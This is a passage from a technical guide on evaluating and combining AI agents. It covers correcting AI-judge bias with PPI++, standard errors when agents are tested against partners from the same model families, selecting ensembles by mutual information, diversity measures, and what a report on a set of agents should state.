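| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
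| Formula, same values for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate values for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Reusing one set of values made the wrong conclusion more extreme. Only PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval missed the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge was nearly useless on Gemma's answers and the two models could not share a correction. A shared correction can mislead even when these values are favourable. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the difference between their values could have been due to chance, but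 the shared correction still put Gemma clearly behind.

Jain and colleagues took the same risk with more success. They estimated the error rates of all 14 judges and the quality of all 14 models together, assuming that each judge's error rates are the same for every model. With human labels for five of the six checked models, their estimate for the sixth was off by an average of 1.2 points. But the six models were very similar, with 86.5% to 95.4% of their comments valid, so guessing the average of the other five, without using any judge, would have been off by only 2.3 points.

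The department should therefore audit a random sample of each agent's own answers and use PPI++ or the audits alone. To compare two agents, it should audit both on the same projects.

### Tests with AI partners

Some agents can only be tested by having them interact with others. Suppose the department wants an agent to negotiate prices with contractors, and tests it against 40 AI agents that play the contractors, ten from each of four model families. The negotiator saves an average of 10%, with a standard deviation of 6 points across partners. If the partners were independent, the standard error would be 6/√40 ≈ 0.9 points.

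Partners from one family may bargain in similar ways. If results correlate at 0.5 between partners from the same family and are uncorrelated between families, each partner's results are correlated with those of the nine others in its family. The 40 partners then count as 40/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 7.3 independent ones, and the standard error is 6/√7.3 = 2.2 points. Adding more partners from these four families could not raise the count above eight.

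*Grouped standard errors* allow for this without requiring an estimate of the correlation. In the simplest version, the department averages the results within each family and treats the four averages as its data. If the average savings are 14%, 12%, 10% and 4%, their standard deviation is 4.3 points, and dividing by √4 gives a standard error of 2.2 points. With only four averages, the 95% interval is wide, from about 3% to 17%. Treating the 40 partners as independent would have given an interval of 8% to 12%.

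Results can depend heavily on an agent's partners. GPT-4.1 belonged to all three income-predicting teams in the earlier table from Madigan and colleagues, yet the teams' accuracy gaps after discussion ranged from 0.077 to 0.136. The form of discussion and the other models' biases account for part of that range, but a test of GPT-4.1 with only one set of partners would not have shown that range.

Familiar partners can also make an agent look better than it is. If the department adjusts the negotiator's instructions until it does well against the 40 partners, the negotiator may end up exploiting those partners' habits. To check for this, the department should leave one family out while making adjustments and then test the negotiator on that family. It can then start over, leaving out each of the other families in turn. If the negotiator saves 12% with the three families used for adjustment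 and 4% with the one left out, the department should expect savings closer to 4% with a contractor whose agent is new to the negotiator.

Both methods assume that different families behave independently, but the evidence from judges suggests otherwise. In Kohli's panel, error correlations averaged about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. If results with negotiating partners were correlated to the same degree, 40 partners would be equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones. Grouping by family would not reveal this, because a habit common to all four families moves their averages together and leaves the differences small. For example, if every language model gives in too easily, the negotiator will do well with each family, including any that the department leaves out. Only negotiations with human contractors, or with agents that work very differently, could expose that error.

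## Choosing agents whose errors differ

Once the works department has measured its agents, it can choose which of them to use together. For averaged cost estimates, it already has the figures it needs. Suppose three agents have biases of −8%, −9% and +12%, and each also varies by 10% around its own bias, independently of the others. The two with the smallest biases have a shared bias of −8.5%, so their average has a typical error of √(8.5² + 10²/2) = 11.1%. Pairing the first agent with the third, which is the least accurate of the three, leaves a shared bias of only +2% and a typical error of 7.3%. (If the biases are stable, the department could instead correct each agent's estimates for its known bias. Only the variances and correlations of the remaining errors would then matter.)

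Votes are harder because pairwise figures do not determine them. The department has to look at which items each candidate gets wrong.

### A weak agent that improves a vote

Suppose agents L and M each answer ten yes-or-no items. L is wrong on items 1, 2 and 3, and M is wrong on items 1, 2 and 4. The department can choose one of two other agents as a third voter.

| Third agent | Items it gets wrong | Its own accuracy | Items the majority gets wrong | Majority's accuracy |
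|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | {1,2,3} | 70% | {1,2,3} | 70% |
| R | {5,6,7,8,9} | 50% | {1,2} | 80% |

The third vote matters only when L and M disagree, which happens on items 3 and 4. P gets one of these right and R gets both. R's five errors don't change the result because L and M outvote it each time. L and M are both wrong on items 1 and 2, so no third voter can raise the majority's accuracy above 80%. An agent that was right only on items 3 and 4 would help the vote as much as R does.

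### Why the choice needs new items

An agent that is right on half of a set of yes-or-no items may be guessing. If R guesses, it had a one-in-four chance of getting both disputed items right, and it will settle only half of such disputes correctly in future. If L and M keep agreeing and erring at the same rates, the majority will then be right on 60% of new items plus half of the disputed 20%, or 70% in total, which is no better than L alone. If the department had tried ten guessing agents, there would have been a 94% chance that at least one of them appeared to raise the majority to 80%.

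The risk grows with the number of combinations, and there are 792 ways to choose five agents from twelve. The department should therefore choose its set on some projects and measure the set's accuracy on others. If it has few projects, it can repeat both the selection and the measurement on several different splits and average the results.

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes a system tested on 50 olympiad-level problems from a mathematics competition. The system chose each answer by a vote among eight attempts by the same model, gpt-oss-120b. Unmodified, it solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. With a prompt that told the model to start by writing code, it solved 41 in the first run but 38 and 34 in two repeats. Nitarach lists 13 changes to the system. If none of them had any effect and each was run once, the best score would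 typically be about 42.

### Selection by mutual information

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, choose agents by *mutual information*, which measures how much a set of answers reduces uncertainty about the correct answer. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, the uncertainty is 1 bit. An answer from an agent with 70% accuracy removes 0.119 bits of it, and one from an agent with 50% accuracy removes none.

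Their method starts with the most informative agent and keeps adding whichever one contributes most to those already chosen. If errors are equally likely whether the right answer is "yes" or "no", a new agent's contribution is

gain = information in its own answers − overlap between its answers and the set's answers + dependence between its errors and the set's errors

The table applies this to the two candidates for joining L and M, in bits.

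| Term | P | R |
|---|---|---|
| Information in its own answers | 0.119 | 0 |
| Overlap with the set's answers | 1.000 | 0.365 |
| Dependence between errors | 0.881 | 0.610 |
| Gain | 0 | 0.245 |

P adds nothing because it repeats L's answers exactly. R's answers are useless on their own but informative alongside the others' answers, because R is always right when L and M disagree. Diversity measures that only penalise overlap miss this benefit. To exploit it, Turkmen and colleagues learn from past items which answer was more often right for each pattern of votes, rather than taking a plain majority.

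They also model how errors coincide. In this model, a *Gaussian copula*, each agent has a hidden score on each item and errs when the score falls below a threshold that depends on its error rate. When all pairs of agents are equally correlated,

score = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × (the agent's own part)

Here U is a part of the score that all agents share, such as how easy the item is, and ρ is the correlation between two agents' hidden scores. Both parts follow a standard normal distribution. In an unlimited set of equally accurate agents, the individual parts balance out, and more than half of the agents err whenever √ρ × U is below the threshold. The lowest error rate that any number of such agents can reach is therefore

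limit = Φ(Φ⁻¹(error rate of one agent) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For agents that are wrong 20% of the time, with a ρ of 0.55, the limit is 12.8%. (A ρ of 0.55 between hidden scores corresponds to an error correlation of only about 0.33 at this error rate, so the two figures are not interchangeable.) The limit applies to agents that are all alike in accuracy and correlation, and an agent of a different kind could take the set below it.

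Turkmen and colleagues tested the selection method on medical questions and on MMLU, a general knowledge test, after converting both to yes-or-no form. They used 80% of the questions to choose the models and learn the vote patterns, and the other 20% to measure the error rate.

| Test | Best single model (one run) | Most accurate models together | Models chosen by mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
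| Medical questions, sets of five from 12 models | 16.9% wrong | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| MMLU, sets of six from 13 models | 15.0% wrong | 14.9% | 14.1% |

The most accurate models together did barely better than the best one alone, and careful selection gained less than one percentage point. On the medical questions, the selection method chose two OpenAI models and one each from the Qwen, Kimi and Gemini families, all at least 72% accurate. A version that ignored the dependence between errors chose two models that were only 66% and 67% accurate immediately after the best one, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

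Using all 13 models on MMLU raised the error rate to about 17.1%. Thirteen yes-or-no votes can form 8,192 patterns, and only 8,000 questions were available to learn what each pattern meant. Five agents can form 32 patterns, so 100 audited projects would give the department about three projects per pattern. It should therefore use smaller sets or a simpler voting rule.

### Estimating useful differences without an answer key

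Calculating mutual information requires known answers, which are expensive. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure useful diversity without known answers. They ran groups of 2 to 16 agents, built from three small open-weight models, on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. The table shows the results for majority votes. A *persona* is an instruction such as "You are a careful logician".

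| Agents in the group | Number needed to match 16 similar agents | Highest accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | 16 | 65.5% |
| Same model, different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models, same prompt | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% |

In the paper's best-known result, two diverse agents were right 67.7% of the time and 16 similar ones 65.3%. This is weak evidence that the diverse agents' errors cancelled, because neither of two voters can outvote the other. If ties are broken at random, a pair's expected accuracy is the average of its members' accuracies, however different their errors are. Any advantage of the pair must then come from better individual agents. The figure for similar agents is also an average over three single-model groups, so the weakest model lowers it.

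Another result in the paper suggests that the conditions differed in more than the number of voters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 50.8% for one agent to 86.5% for two voters with the same persona. Two independent agents with 50.8% accuracy would produce at least one right answer only 76% of the time.

Yang and colleagues attribute the benefit of diversity to the number of distinct contributions agents make, which they estimate with a measure called K*. A program converts each agent's written reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar the lists are. K* is the Vendi score of these similarities, so a higher value means more varied reasoning. The next table gives K* and the accuracy of majority votes on ARC, a set of science questions.

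| Agents in the group | K* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | 1.201 | 81.3% |
| Same model, different personas | 1.349 | 81.5% |
| Different models, same prompt | 1.245 | 83.8% |
| Different models and personas | 1.521 | 87.5% |

K* does not separate useful differences from irrelevant ones. Giving agents personas raised K* more than three times as much as using different models did, but barely changed accuracy. When the agents debated, personas raised K* but accuracy fell slightly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that K* measures differences in meaning, and that these differences may not matter for the task.

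They therefore also calculate K* separately for agents with right and wrong answers, and find that accurate groups have more variety among the right answers. This split needs an answer key, so it loses the main advantage of K*. The finding may also be partly circular, since an accurate group has more right answers than wrong ones, and a larger collection of texts can contain more variety.

The compression measure that Tieman and Markou related to shared errors also works without an answer key. With C(x) as the compressed size of text *x*, the distance between two texts is

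distance = [C(x and y together) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 together, the distance is 50/120 = 0.42. If they need 210 bytes together, it is 0.92. Some of this distance reflects how often each text uses particular characters. To remove that part, Tieman and Markou scrambled every response 20 times and subtracted the distance predicted from the scrambled versions.

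To calculate the distances, they used 50 responses from each model to each of 100 prompts. More distant pairs tended to share fewer errors on the ten tests, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten tests but clearly different from zero on only four. Without the correction for characters, distant pairs tended to share slightly more errors.

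A correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in the rankings. That could help the department shortlist candidates before it has audited any projects, but it is far too little to predict whether two particular agents will fail together.

### Recognising the right answer

Even when agents' errors differ, a vote can miss right answers that some of them gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the 305 multiple-choice questions, but the vote of 15 models scored 84.3%. The average model scored 74.6% and the best model 90.5%.

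The last figure shows that at least one model nearly always gave the right answer, but it doesn't show that any model had good grounds for its answer. Each question had four options, so at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. The paper's conclusion that the models collectively "know" the answer therefore doesn't follow from this figure.

Maryanskyy and colleagues call the difficulty of picking out the right answer the *selection bottleneck*. They describe a method of selection by how far it raises quality from that of a random member's answer (0) to that of the best answer available (1). A diverse set does better than the best single model only if the method scores above

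threshold = (best single model − average member) / (best available answer − average member)

On the Colombian questions, the threshold is (90.5 − 74.6)/(98.4 − 74.6) = 0.67. The majority vote scored (84.3 − 74.6)/(98.4 − 74.6) = 0.41, so it beat the average model but not the best one. In their own pilot study, Maryanskyy and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.57. Their diverse team gained nothing from voting but did well when AI judges picked the best answer. When a model merged the team's answers into one text, the win rate against a single model was only 0.179, or 0.312 according to independent judges.

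Weak members also do less harm when the selector is good. Replacing GPT-5.4 in the diverse team with the weaker Claude Haiku raised the win rate from 0.810 to 0.929. Independent judges also found an increase, from 0.611 to 0.726. Maryanskyy and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the swap also changed the mix of companies behind the team's models, so the comparison needs repeating.

They assume that copies of one model give a selector nothing to choose between. That may be true for their open-ended tasks but seems wrong for mathematics. The organisers of Nitarach's competition estimated that gpt-oss-120b solved about 45.5 of 50 problems at least once in 20 attempts, while voting among eight attempts solved an average of 39.3. Some of this gap comes from the extra attempts, but some right answers were probably outvoted by a more common wrong one.

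The department therefore needs a check that does not share the agents' errors, such as running a program's tests or comparing a claimed cost increase with the invoices. An AI judge is a weaker check, since a panel of nine provided about as much independent information as two.

### Ways to make agents differ

Yang and colleagues found that changing the model helped more than changing the persona, and Nogueira and colleagues found that the model mattered more than the prompt for generated code. But the gain over a strong single model is often small. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what share of a group, such as women, would find an online comment toxic, then compared the estimates with ratings from members of that group. Averaging similar-sized models from different families reduced the error consistently but modestly, and the mixture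 was often still worse than its best member. Mixing sizes within one family reduced the error less.

Changing the prompt can alter an agent's bias. When Amin and colleagues added definitions, rating levels and examples to one model's prompt, the model's bias shifted and could change sign. Averaging the outputs from two prompts with opposite biases could therefore be worthwhile, if the biases persist on new items.

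Evidence conflicts on whether varying the prompt helps when answers are combined by vote. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (Rosales and Miret, 2025) found that, on three sets of yes-or-no questions, rephrasing a question for one model consistently produced better majority votes than asking different models. The mixtures of models typically scored between their best and worst members. This may be because every vote comes from a strong model when the question is rephrased, while mixing models brings in weaker ones.

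Nitarach, however, gained nothing by telling the eight attempts to use different problem-solving strategies. Three such mixtures scored 40, 40 and 38, all within the normal variation around 39.3. Switching to a smaller model from the same family lowered the score by about eight problems. Nitarach attributes these results to the attempts' errors already being uncorrelated or negatively correlated, but the calculation behind this explanation cannot show that. It estimates the correlation within each problem separately, which for *N* attempts always gives −1/(*N* − 1) unless all of them are right or all are wrong.

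The ARC results show that personas, a kind of prompt, can change the text a great deal without changing the errors much.

Raising the **temperature** mainly adds noise. It did little to improve Amin and colleagues' estimates, and Nitarach found no setting clearly better than the usual one. But the effect can depend on the prompt. In *Stable LLM Ensemble* (2025), raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.5 increased a group's F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) from 0.557 to 0.636 when the prompts contained representative examples. With random examples, the score barely changed, going from 0.596 to 0.591.

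**Tools** can give an agent information that the others lack, which rewording cannot do. Two of the hardest Colombian questions were about a government resolution that the models had not received, and a search tool might have found it. But if every agent relies on the same search tool, a misleading first result can mislead them all. Yang and colleagues list tools as a source of diversity but do not test them, so tools are the least studied of the five changes.

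Adding a person may change the errors more than any of these. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) paired programs written by models with programs written by people. This improved reliability by factors of about 2.3, 8.2 and 15.2 on three programming problems, whatever the model's temperature. Different test cases were difficult for people and for models, while different models shared many faults.

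The department could start with its most accurate agent and try adding others of similar accuracy that use a different model or have access to different information. It should keep an added agent only if the group's results on new projects improve by more than they vary between repeated runs.

### What to report

A report on a set of agents should state:

- each agent's model version, instructions, settings and tools, and the dates of the runs
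- the number and kind of items, how the department established the right answers, and how often agents refused
- each agent's accuracy and bias profile, and the set's shared bias and spread, with intervals
- the number of joint errors, and the baseline behind any claim that the agents fail together too often
- how the group combines or selects answers, and whether agents saw each other's answers first, since discussion can remove diversity
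- how many agents and combinations the department tried before choosing this one
- the group's result on items that played no part in the choice, beside the results of its average member and of the best single agent, also chosen beforehand
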